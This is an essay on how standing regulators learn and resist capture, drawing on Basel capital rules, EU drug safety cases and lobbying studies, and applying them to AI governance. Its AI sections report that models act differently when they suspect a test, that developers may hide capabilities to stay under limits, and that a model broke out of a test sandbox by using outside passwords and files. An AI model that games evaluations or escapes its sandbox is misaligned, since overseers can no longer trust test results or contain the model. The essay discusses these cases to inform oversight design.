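The Basel Committee tightened its cryptoasset standard in 2024, more than a year before banks had to apply it. The revision may have been good, but the Committee can't have based it on the rule's results, because there weren't any yet. A standing body can learn from a rule only after someone measures its results, and someone should then measure the correction too, since it can also fail.

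The main case in the Committee's record is internal models, which supporters of fixed rules cite as an example of a duty that weakened without an amendment. The case is also a good test of whether a standing body notices such a problem and what it does next.

### How a model sets a bank's capital

Under the simple method, known as the standardised approach, supervisors set the risk weights. Under Basel II, an unsecured loan to a company without a credit rating had a weight of 100%. A bank with permission to use its own model estimates the probability that the company will default within a year. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much the company would owe if it defaulted, how much of that the bank would lose, and how long the loan will last. It then puts these numbers into a formula that the Committee wrote.

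The formula starts with the default rate in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand years:

bad-year default rate = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(PD) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)]

PD is the ordinary yearly probability of default, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and R measures how much companies tend to get into trouble together. For a company with a PD of 0.38%, R is about 0.22 and the bad-year default rate is about 8.3%. If the bank loses 45% of what each defaulter owes, it loses about 3.8% of its lending that year. The formula subtracts the loss expected in a normal year, which leaves about 3.6%. Under Basel II, adjustments for the length of the loan and a general safety margin raised this figure to 5.2%, equal to a risk weight of 65%.

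If the true PD were 0.54%, the same loan would need capital of about 6.1%. A bank that underestimates PD can therefore hold less capital, and the reduction is proportionally largest for the safest borrowers.

The Committee had a good reason to try this. Under Basel I, a bank could pick the riskiest loans in a category and earn more interest without holding more capital. A model that measured risk accurately would have ended this practice.

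### What banks reported when capital depended on it

Germany's change to internal models, which began in 2007, let researchers check how honest the estimates were. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used loan records from 1,603 German banks. Only 45 of them, mostly very large, adopted internal models, but those 45 held about half of the loans.

Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, over as long as five years. In the meantime, each bank reported default estimates for both approved and unapproved groups, but only the estimates for approved groups determined its capital. Two banks might lend to the same company in the same year, when only one of them could reduce its required capital by estimating a lower risk of default. Both were estimating the same company's risk, so their estimates should have been about the same.

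Banks' risk estimates were 22% to 29% lower for loans where the estimates were used to set required capital, which cut that capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. Yet the banks charged higher interest on these loans than on the others, even to the same company in the same year. Behn and colleagues take this as a sign that the banks knew how risky the loans were.

They also compared the estimates with what happened afterwards:

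| Bank's estimate of the yearly chance of default | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital required on the bank's estimate | Capital required on actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times as high | 1.9% | 6.1% |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | 6.7% | 9.4% |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 times | 13.5% | 14.3% |

The capital figures are shares of the unsecured part of each loan. Using actual default rates would have raised the banks' capital requirement for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

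German banks already had to validate each approved model every year and adjust it if defaults didn't match the estimates. This procedure was meant to correct errors, but the banks kept underestimating defaults in every year up to 2012, when the data end. Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. The estimates for existing loans didn't change when those loans moved to the new method, and supervisors might have noticed if they had. The gap between estimated and actual defaults was larger for loans made after the reform. A loan officer may, for example, have had less reason to record doubts about a company's managers once those doubts raised the bank's capital requirement.

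*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) found a pattern similar to the German one at 115 banks in 21 OECD countries. After supervisors approved a bank's models, its average risk weight fell from 51.5% to 48.6%. For a typical bank with unchanged assets and capital, that would raise the reported capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21%.

The fall was larger at banks that were short of capital, and in countries where supervisors had many such banks to watch. It was smaller where the law gave outside auditors stronger duties. These differences suggest that the fall wasn't only due to innocent causes, such as banks switching to safer loans, measuring risk more accurately or making honest mistakes. Among banks that later failed or needed rescue, average risk weights rose beforehand at those using the simple method, as one would expect. They didn't rise at banks using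 their own models, and they fell at the weakest of these.

The evidence that banks hadn't just switched to safer loans is weaker. Few banks published a detailed breakdown of their lending, and in that much smaller sample the average fall was no longer statistically clear. The fall remained among weakly capitalised banks, which had the most to gain.

### The Committee's own test

In its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), the Basel Committee asked 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions to estimate the risk of lending to the same list of governments, banks and companies. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were.

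The Committee then calculated how much these differences would change a capital ratio of 10%. For 22 of the 32 banks, the ratio would move by less than one percentage point. At the extremes it would move by about two points in either direction, so two banks with identical loans and capital might report ratios of roughly 8% and 12%.

According to the report, data on more than 100 banks suggested that up to three quarters of the variation in their credit risk weights came from real differences in what they owned. The borrowers on the test list rarely default, so the banks had few past defaults on which to base their estimates.

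But the exercise could only compare banks with each other, because nobody knew the true risk. If all 32 had underestimated it by half, their estimates would have matched and the Committee would have found nothing wrong. Behn and colleagues could detect such an error because they had data on actual defaults.

### The 72.5% floor

The measurement led to a correction. The Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017) lists reducing the excessive variation in risk-weighted assets as a key objective and refers to the Committee's own studies. Its *Finalising Basel III* (2017) acknowledges that banks have an incentive to minimise risk weights when their own models set the minimum capital.

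The new rules ended the use of internal models for shares and for operational risk. Banks could no longer use the advanced version for loans to other banks and to companies with revenue above €500 million. Where models remained, the Committee set minimum values for the default estimates. It also added an output floor, under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give.

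Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans with a standard weight of 100%, and its model cuts the average weight to 40%:

| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised approach | $100 billion | $8 billion |
| Internal model, no floor | $40 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Internal model with the floor | $72.5 billion | $5.8 billion |

The floor removes any reward for reporting an average below 72.5%, but it doesn't make the model more accurate. If the model produced an average of 80%, which is above the floor, the bank would need $6.4 billion in capital. It would still save $1.6 billion, whether or not its loans were that safe. A bank whose loans deserve a weight of 40% must hold $2.6 billion more than the risk requires, which gives it a reason to replace some safe loans with riskier ones that pay more. Basel I had a more severe form of this problem, which internal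 models were supposed to solve.

The Committee had also learned from an earlier floor, which was based on Basel I. Countries had interpreted that floor differently, and many banks no longer calculated the Basel I figures. The new floor uses figures from the current standardised approach, which banks can calculate more easily.

It is too early to say whether the correction works. The floor starts at 50% and rises in steps. Under the Committee's timetable, which the pandemic delayed, it doesn't reach 72.5% until January 2028. A study like the German one could then test whether banks' estimates have moved closer to actual defaults.

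### Basel III's results and the failures of 2023

The Basel Committee has tried to measure the effects of the earlier Basel III rules. Its *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022) found that banks had become more resilient, and that the banks the reforms affected most had improved most. This comparison is useful because a general recovery after the crisis would probably have helped the less affected banks too. The most affected banks also saw a larger fall in the cost of raising money. The evaluation found no robust evidence that they lent less, but it did find that the rules had become more complex.

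Some of these results were almost automatic, because banks that are required to hold more capital usually do. The evaluation therefore also used market prices, which suggested that investors thought banks had become safer. But the Committee was evaluating its own reforms, and it covered only those in force by 2019, which left out the output floor. Most of the data also came from years with low interest rates and a steady economy.

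A harder test came three months later, when interest rates had risen sharply. Between March and May 2023, three American regional banks failed and Credit Suisse, one of the world's most important banks, needed a rescue. Silicon Valley Bank lost more than $40 billion of deposits on 9 March and expected to lose another $100 billion the next day, according to the Basel Committee's *Report on the 2023 banking turmoil* (2023). The bank faced losing deposits worth about two thirds of its total assets in two days, while Basel's main liquidity rule assumes a stress lasting 30 days.

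We can learn little from the American failures about whether the Basel rules work, because, as FSI's *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026) points out, most of the failed banks were not subject to Basel III. Credit Suisse was, and its figures looked healthy. Its ratio on Basel's measure of stable long-term funding was 136% in the third quarter of 2022 and never fell below the 100% minimum. The bank also had plenty of liquid assets, but it had reserved a large part of them for daily operations and couldn't use that part to pay departing depositors.

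Supervisors had noticed many of the problems. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Basel Committee concluded that rules alone were unlikely to catch such risks in time, and that supervisors had to be willing to act before a bank broke a rule. Some supervisors find this difficult, because a bank that meets every requirement can challenge them in court.

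The Committee quickly published a frank account of what went wrong. A follow-up in October 2024 included new figures on how fast deposits left the failing banks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee publishes G20 progress report on the 2023 banking turmoil* (2024). Deposits had left far faster than the liquidity rules assume. Yet FSI reports that in March 2026 the Committee was still exploring options for changing the rules and had not yet corrected them.

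### Valproate and hydroxyethyl starch

PRAC's best-known case of learning concerns valproate, an effective epilepsy drug that doctors also prescribe for bipolar disorder. About 10% of children whose mothers take it during pregnancy have a birth defect, compared with 2% to 3% of other children. Between 30% and 40% of children exposed to it in the womb may have developmental problems, such as learning to talk late.

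In 2014, after a PRAC review, the EU told doctors not to give valproate to girls and women who could become pregnant unless other treatments had failed. It also introduced educational material about the risks for doctors and patients. In 2017 France asked for a new review because of concerns that these measures weren't working. At PRAC's first public hearing that September, patients and families described women who had never received the warnings.

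The committee concluded that the 2014 measures were insufficient, and the EU tightened them in 2018. Women who could become pregnant may now take valproate only if they join a pregnancy prevention programme, which includes effective contraception, pregnancy tests and a yearly review by a specialist. The EU banned valproate during pregnancy for bipolar disorder, and for epilepsy unless no other treatment works. Companies had to put a warning on the box and study whether the new measures had any effect.

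The sequence was similar for hydroxyethyl starch, but it ended with a suspension. Hospitals gave this fluid through a drip to patients who had lost blood or had dangerously low blood pressure. In a 2012 trial by Perner and colleagues, 51% of patients with severe sepsis who received it died within 90 days, compared with 43% of those who received an ordinary salt solution. In 2013 the EU stopped its use in patients who had sepsis or burns or were critically ill, but still allowed it for sudden blood loss when simpler fluids weren't enough.

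The EU also made companies study how hospitals used the product, and the studies found that some doctors were still giving it to patients in the excluded groups. PRAC recommended a suspension in January 2018. After further discussion, national regulators kept it on the market, but only for hospitals with trained staff. A later study found that doctors were still breaking the restrictions. PRAC again recommended suspension, which the Commission ordered in May 2022.

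In both cases somebody measured whether doctors followed the rule, and the findings led to a stricter rule. That is closer to real learning than anything in the liquidity case. But PRAC already knew in 2013 that the starch was dangerous for patients with sepsis. Over the next nine years it learned that labels and training wouldn't keep the product away from them.

### Whether warnings change what doctors do

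These two cases could be exceptions, since most label changes get much less attention. *Measuring the impact of medicines regulatory interventions* (Goedecke et al., 2018) reviewed 153 studies of what happened after regulators in Europe and elsewhere acted on a medicine. Just over half measured changes in how much people used it. Only 27% measured effects on patients' health, and the rest mostly measured whether doctors knew about the warning or had changed their practice. Few studies covered unintended effects, such as patients switching to another medicine with its own risks.

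The methods were often weak as well. More than a quarter of the studies described the figures without any statistical test. Suppose doctors write 1,000 prescriptions a month for a medicine, and the number is falling by ten every month. Regulators issue a warning, and a year later the number is 870. The earlier trend alone would have brought it down to 880, so the warning may have prevented only ten prescriptions a month, but a simple before-and-after comparison would show a fall of 13%. About a third of the studies used a method that accounts for the earlier trend.

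Newer studies that do this have had fairly discouraging results. Abtahi and colleagues (2023) examined the 2018 valproate measures in five European countries and found only a small effect on use. A substantial number of women were still becoming pregnant while taking the drug. Also in 2023, EMA reported that its restrictions on fluoroquinolones, a group of antibiotics with rare but disabling side effects, had a modest impact in six countries.

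Since 2016, PRAC has had a strategy for measuring the impact of its work, which is partly why the disappointing results are public. It has also responded to patients switching drugs. In 2023 it recommended a pregnancy prevention programme for topiramate, another epilepsy drug, after a large study linked the drug to developmental problems.

### When a model suspects a test

Both bodies could learn because some failures were obvious, such as a company that stopped repaying its loan or a hospital that gave a fluid to a patient who shouldn't have had it. But much of the evidence about AI comes from tests, and a model may detect that it is being tested.

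The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example by giving it a chance to deceive someone. The finding makes good behaviour in the test much weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test.

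Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model breaks its instructions in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it is suspicious 96% of the time, evaluators will measure

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% = 1.36%.

In ordinary use, where little looks like a test, the true failure rate could be close to 10%. Only about 40 of 1,000 trials would be free of suspicion, with perhaps four failures among them. A committee that met every month and revised its rules based on the 1.36% would then be learning from a figure that was far too low.

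A developer may also understate a model's hacking ability, because a high test score could trigger expensive duties. The German study suggests catching this by comparing what a company reports when the answer costs it money with what it says when it doesn't. For example, a developer might tell the regulator that a model is mediocre at finding software flaws while advertising it to security firms as the best available, much as a bank might call a borrower safe but charge it a high interest rate.

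A regulator could also copy the Basel exercise by having several evaluators test the same model. Large differences in their results would show that at least some of them were wrong. Close agreement would not prove them right, because a model that hid an ability from one evaluator could hide it from all of them.

PRAC's experience suggests that regulators should measure whether people follow a restriction, as well as whether the test behind it was right. If a rule limits a model to vetted customers, the regulator should check the developer's access records a few months later. It should also check whether the excluded customers moved to another model.

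### The dispute over perplexity

A current argument between two AI companies shows how hard it is to choose a measure. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

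Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the one that really came next, then over a text with N steps

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ].

Suppose a model predicts three words and gives the right ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would bar developers from going below a set level without showing their safeguards.

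The measure takes little compute and remains useful even when models answer every question on a test correctly. A model that has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, probably also has less opportunity to fake a bad result, since nobody is asking it to do anything.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that relying on it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. That training can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it any better at predicting text.

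A developer subject to a limit would want its model to look worse than it is. It could leave anything resembling the test text out of the training data, then teach the model the missing skills through reinforcement learning. The model's perplexity would stay within the limit while the model became more dangerous. German banks had the same kind of choice, and their estimates went wrong mostly on new loans, where supervisors had the least to compare them with.

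Kaplan's criticism counts most against using perplexity alone. The Basel Committee now sets a crude minimum beneath the refined calculation, and banks must satisfy both. An AI agreement could similarly require full safety tests for any model that either falls below a certain perplexity or can complete long tasks without help. Companies would look for ways around both measures, so somebody would have to watch for that and adjust them. Anthropic and OpenAI sell models that the limits would restrain, so neither is a neutral judge of the measures.

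The limits might also need frequent attention. METR calculated from the record OpenAI published in November that the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

### Learning without a standing body

Supporters of standing bodies can concede these failures and reply that a fixed statute usually has no such process. Nobody is required to find out what the statute achieved or to respond to the findings if someone does.

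A legislature can, however, require a review in the law itself. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. But California's yearly review under SB 53 covers only definitions, so the state can complete it without checking whether any company's safety framework has prevented an accident.

Legislatures also sometimes learn without a scheduled review. Congress passed a stricter floor, the Collins Amendment, in 2010, seven years before the Basel Committee agreed on its output floor. In the example above, the amendment would require a large American bank to hold the full $8 billion, while the Committee's floor allows $5.8 billion. Congress had less evidence about internal models than the Committee later had, but it had just seen a financial crisis, and it didn't need other countries to agree.

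The more serious objection to both statutes and standing bodies is that some lessons come too late. French health authorities estimated in 2017 that valproate had caused major birth defects in 2,150 to 4,100 children in France since 1967. The later restrictions at least protected other families. If somebody used an AI model to start a pandemic, millions of people could die before any committee met to discuss the model's tests. For dangers like that, a regulator has to set a strict limit beforehand or learn from much smaller failures.

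Developers already correct some smaller failures. Anthropic tested whether its models would use passwords or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. That looks like a large improvement. But suspicions of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Finding out how much of the improvement was real would require checking what the model does during ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test.

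## Whether industry captures standing bodies

Regulators learn much of what they know from the companies they oversee. German supervisors, for instance, relied on default estimates from banks, which could hold less capital if they kept those estimates low. Critics of standing bodies expect a worse problem, regulatory capture, in which officials who deal with the same few companies year after year come to serve those companies' interests.

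### How an industry gets its way

The economist Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and that it mainly benefits them. An established industry may prefer protection from competitors to a cash subsidy, because any newcomer could claim a share of the cash. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since 1938.

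He also compared American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be stricter where railways carried freight over short distances, since trucks were most competitive on short trips. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that served one railway station could carry 14,000 pounds, but a truck that served two or more, and so competed with the railway, could carry only 7,000.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. He was writing about legislatures as much as agencies, and part of the article explains how a small group with a lot at stake obtains legislation that most voters would reject if they understood it. His theory therefore gives no reason to prefer a statute to a standing body.

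Later writers describe four main routes to capture. The first is money, such as donations to a politician's campaign or fees that pay for an agency's staff. *Bank Lobbying* (Igan and Lambert, 2019), an International Monetary Fund working paper, discusses the other three. An official who hopes for a better-paid job in banking has a reason to be friendly to banks, or to write rules so complicated that banks will need to hire someone who understands them. An official who needs information that only banks have may offer them gentler treatment in return. And officials who talk to bankers every week, but hardly ever to the public, may come to see most questions as bankers do. This last route, often called intellectual capture, doesn't require dishonesty.

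### What would prove it

People often accuse regulators of capture on thin evidence. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission because it would come to take the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, note that it proves only that Olney expected the railways to capture it.

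They also reject Stigler's advice to work out what a law was for by looking at who gained from it. Nearly every rule benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. In their view, a charge of capture has to show three things:

- what the public interest required, stated clearly enough that someone could prove it wrong;
- that policy moved away from that and towards the industry's interest;
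- that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

If an AI committee lowers the pass mark on its cyber test a month after a developer complains, industry may have captured it, or the developer may have shown that the test failed harmless models, in which case the committee only corrected a mistake. To establish capture, a critic would need to know why the old pass mark was right and what the committee members were thinking when they changed it.

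This test is very demanding. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, says that perhaps no known case would pass it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real capture. Intellectual capture seems especially easy to miss, since an industry needs to put little pressure on officials who already share its outlook.

Moss and Carpenter also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off if the regulation were removed or completely replaced, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the regulation's benefit to the public but doesn't eliminate it. They suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. If so, finding some industry influence over a standing body isn't enough reason to reject it. A weakly captured committee that still updates its tests might protect people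 better than a statute that requires useless tests.

### Who reached the Basel Committee first

Researchers disagree about how much banks control the Basel Committee, one of the most closely studied international regulators. Lall (2009) argues in *Why Basel II Failed and Why Any Basel III is Doomed* that large international banks captured the negotiations over Basel II. He used Committee documents, press releases and interviews to trace four topics from the first proposals to the final text.

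He measures the public interest by the aims the Committee listed in 1999. The first was to keep at least as much capital in the banking system as before. Yet the Committee's impact studies predicted that banks using the advanced models would need less, by an average of 15.5% in one study.

Lall explains this mainly by timing. The Institute of International Finance, an association of major banks, was already lobbying for the use of banks' own risk measures in November 1997, ten months before the Committee announced that it would revise its rules. A former chairman of the Committee had helped found the institute. The chairman during the Basel II talks, William McDonough, had worked at a Chicago bank for 22 years.

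The first draft, in June 1999, had only a few paragraphs on letting banks use internal ratings. The second, in January 2001, described the method in full, after the Committee's credit risk group had worked on it with the institute. Small American banks protested mostly after the second draft, and by then the Committee did not want to throw away years of work. When five large emerging economies objected at a private meeting in 2002, McDonough accused them of trying to "derail the whole process".

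Some of the concessions were large. Securitisation lets banks bundle loans and sell slices of the bundle to investors. The 1999 draft gave the safest slices a risk weight of 20%, but the final text allowed a weight as low as 7% for banks using the advanced approach. At 7%, the capital required for a $100 million holding fell from $1.6 million to $560,000. Highly rated slices like these later caused some of the biggest losses of the subprime mortgage crisis.

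Lall's evidence that lobbying caused the changes is weak. He shows that banks asked for changes and later got them, but regulators had their own reasons to replace Basel I, which encouraged banks to pick the riskiest loans in each category. Regulators may also have found the banks' arguments convincing, even though some turned out to be wrong. Lall chose topics on which the final text fell short of the Committee's aims, so his evidence can't show how often banks' lobbying failed. His prediction that Basel III was doomed was too pessimistic, since Basel III did raise capital requirements.

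Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, studied archives and interviewed people who took part in the same negotiations. Young found that lobbyists had unprecedented access to the Committee but often failed to get what they wanted, and that their influence sometimes made the rules stricter.

*Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation*, an earlier thesis (Young, 2010), compares lobbying campaigns at the international level and in five countries. A campaign's success depended heavily on whether other businesses opposed it. Lobbying could work only if several conditions were met, none of which was enough by itself.

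This kind of evidence has its own bias, because officials don't like to admit that lobbyists swayed them, and archives contain only what people wrote down. Failed campaigns also vary in importance. A bank that lost ten arguments over definitions but won the one over internal models would have done very well. So Lall and Young may both be right about the events they describe, because Lall mostly explains a few important victories, while Young asks how reliably lobbying works.

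### Counting wins and losses

A 2015 article by Goldbach tries to settle the question by counting. It compares the positions of nine groups with the final text of Basel II. A group scores a point for each position that the text adopted and loses one for each that the text rejected. These were the three most active groups:

| Group | Positions adopted | Positions rejected | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
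| Basel Committee | 28 | 17 | 62% |
| US regulators | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| Banks operating across borders | 17 | 26 | 40% |

On these figures, the banks lost more often than they won. But every position counts the same, whether it was worth billions or almost nothing, and a position that the Committee adopted from the banks early on would count as a success for both. Goldbach's article also carries a disclaimer that its views are not those of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, which sits on the Committee.

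Goldbach concludes that two kinds of alliance shaped Basel II. Regulators worked with international banks to agree on common rules, while politicians and firms within each country joined to protect their own position. The second kind matters for anyone designing an international AI body, and a study from Frankfurt has examined a similar alliance.

### Regulators and their national champions

*The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) examines the positions that regulators from Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the United States took on 30 issues in Basel II and Basel III. It compares them with the public comments of each country's largest banks, its "national champions". The Basel Committee doesn't publish what each member argued for, so the study relies mainly on leaks to a trade magazine, Risk.net, for the regulators' positions.

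Regulators opposed a proposal in 36 of the 172 recorded cases, and their national champion opposed it in all 36. They were much more likely to object when a proposal would hurt their own champion more than foreign ones:

| Position of the national champions | Regulator opposed the proposal | Regulator did not | Share opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own champion more opposed than foreign ones | 28 | 8 | 78% |
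| All equally opposed | 8 | 75 | 10% |
| Own champion not opposed | 0 | 53 | 0% |

In 83 cases the regulators didn't oppose a rule that their champion bank disliked, so they weren't simply obeying their banks. But they were very reluctant to accept a rule that put their champion at a disadvantage.

Haselmann and colleagues found no sign that regulators listened to small banks where those banks together had a bigger share of the market. This makes it less likely that regulators sided with large banks to protect their country's economy. The tendency to side with large banks was strongest among regulators who had worked for one, which suggests that careers and personal ties were partly responsible.

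Public speeches show a similar pattern. Andreas Dombret, who headed banking supervision at the Bundesbank, said in October 2015 that an output floor was a reasonable approach. By November 2016 he opposed one, but the Committee adopted the floor anyway.

Because the Committee needs every member's agreement, one country's objection can weaken a rule for all of them. Haselmann and colleagues judged that the Committee diluted, dropped or badly delayed 11 of the 30 proposals, particularly those that affected some national champions more than others. American and British regulators resisted rules that would hurt investment banks, while European regulators blocked many that would raise capital requirements.

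The study's main weakness is its reliance on leaks. When Haselmann and colleagues found no record of a regulator's position, they counted the regulator as not opposed. Journalists may have been more likely to report a regulator's objection when a big bank was complaining about the same thing, and that would exaggerate the pattern in the table. The study also can't fully separate loyalty to a bank from honest agreement with it.

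Another study of Basel III is *When Does Finance Win?* (Commain, 2022), a doctoral thesis on European lobbying. Commain measured how far the rules changed on 29 issues between the first proposal and the final text, and used text analysis of consultation replies to see who had asked for each change. Commain then looked for combinations of circumstances that went with lobbying success.

To influence rules, financial groups usually needed to act together, but they also needed favourable conditions outside their control. Commain tested several, including how complicated and how new a rule was, and how firmly politicians had promised to be strict. The need for such conditions helps explain how banks could win important concessions on Basel III and still end up with demanding new rules that they had opposed. The thesis relies largely on written replies, so it may miss what bankers told officials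 in private.

### How much the Basel studies prove

Most of these studies compare a draft with a final rule, which can overstate or understate industry's influence. Suppose a committee publishes a draft that requires 12% capital and settles on 10%. By this measure, the banks won a cut of two percentage points. They won nothing if the committee had always wanted 10% and started high to leave room for bargaining, and they won far more if they had talked officials down from 15% before the draft appeared.

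Even so, there is good evidence of weak capture. Large banks had better access than anyone else, regulators tended to protect their own national champions, and some important proposals were weakened. But banks also lost many arguments, and Basel III left them with more capital than before, so the evidence for strong capture is poor. None of these studies compares the Committee with a legislature that faced the same banks over the same rules, so they don't show which would have resisted the banks better.

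Banks also had a second chance to influence the rules in each country. American regulators, for example, allowed the internal models that the Committee's large exposures standard had ruled out.

### Drug company money and PRAC

About nine-tenths of the European Medicines Agency's income comes from fees that companies pay, and most of the rest comes from the EU budget. Since 2014 companies have also paid for much of PRAC's own work, such as its assessments of safety reports and referrals. The agency passes part of the money to the national regulators whose staff carry out the assessments.

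The fees give the agency a general reason to want a healthy drug industry, which is less dangerous than a reason to please a particular company. EU law sets the fees, and a company pays the same amount whether PRAC clears its medicine or recommends a ban. A company also can't choose a different safety committee if it wants to sell in the EU.

The agency is fairly strict about its experts' personal interests. Nobody can sit on PRAC while working for a drug company or owning shares in one. Members declare their interests every year, and the agency publishes the declarations. Many restrictions based on a past job end after three years, but someone who led the development of a medicine can never take part in decisions about it. A member who plans to join a company must say so and faces restrictions immediately.

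Some of this followed public embarrassment. The agency's director, Thomas Lönngren, left at the end of 2010 and soon began advising companies. In 2011 and 2012 the European Parliament delayed approving the agency's accounts, partly because of conflicts of interest.

The best-known accusation against PRAC itself concerns vaccines against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer. In 2015 the committee reviewed reports that some girls had developed long-term pain or a racing heart after vaccination, and concluded that the evidence did not support a link. The Nordic Cochrane Centre, a research group in Copenhagen, complained in 2016 that the agency had let manufacturers search their own databases for cases without properly checking their work. It also objected to some experts' ties to industry and to the secrecy of the discussions, which it said had hidden disagreement among the experts.

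The centre took the complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. In October 2017 the Ombudsman found no maladministration, though she suggested that the agency be more open about its documents. She examined whether the agency had followed a fair procedure, not whether its scientific conclusion was correct. Later studies have mostly supported that conclusion. The complaint about the databases is still relevant because PRAC routinely asks companies to analyse their own data.

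EU courts have also ruled on experts' interests in cases about approving new medicines. In March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal to approve Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, because an expert consulted in the review had ties to a competing product. The company only had to show a reasonable doubt about the expert's impartiality, not prove bias. The court was more lenient in a 2023 case about a cancer drug, holding that a job at a university hospital did not by itself disqualify an expert. Drug companies brought both challenges, so the conflict rules that protect the public from experts who favor industry also give companies a way to challenge experts who don't.

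No published study appears to have tested whether PRAC members' declared interests affect their decisions. The closest evidence is *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), which examined US committee votes from 1997 to 2011. Members with a financial tie only to the company whose product was under review supported it about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for members with no ties. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such tendency. PRAC's rules would exclude or restrict many people with ties like these, so the result may not apply there. Researchers could run the same test on PRAC, because the European Medicines Agency already publishes the declarations and minutes.

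### Lobbying legislatures

A fair comparison must also count companies' influence on legislators. Igan and Lambert describe a study of 47 financial bills that Congress considered between 1999 and 2006. None of the bills that would have tightened regulation became law, while 16% of those that would have loosened it did. Members of Congress were more likely to switch to supporting a looser bill when the affected firms had spent more on lobbying.

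Lobbying also seemed to sway American bank regulators. In another study they describe, banks that lobbied were about 45% less likely to face a severe enforcement action. These banks then took more risks and performed worse, which makes it harder to believe that they had only given regulators useful information.

The review rests mainly on four studies by its own authors, all from the United States and none about Basel. Riskier banks may also be more inclined to lobby, so some of the link may not be cause and effect. But the review finds similar problems in Congress and in the agencies, so writing rules into statute may not protect them from industry influence.

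AI companies are now spending heavily on politics. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta spent more than $26 million, much of it on subjects other than AI. Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It wants a single national framework for AI and opposes many state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. By early 2026 Meta had put tens of millions of dollars into its own political groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

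Industry pressure can weaken a statute, as it did with the RAISE Act. Both chambers passed a version with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After companies lobbied the governor, she agreed to sign it only with changes, which cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. However, many technology companies also supported a federal plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1 in July 2025.

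In theory, a company has to win only once to shape a statute, but has to keep winning to control a standing body. The public also gets repeated chances to oppose the company, which could make a standing body harder to capture, but it rarely uses them. Newspapers cover a vote on an AI bill, and voters can punish a legislator for it, but hardly anyone except the companies that have to pass a cyber test will read its third revision.

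Companies can keep lobbying after a statute passes, for amendments, smaller enforcement budgets or a federal law that overrides the states. A statute is still harder to relax than a committee's rule, but companies that dislike a test written into a statute can wait for it to go out of date instead of lobbying to change it.

### Why AI would be a hard case

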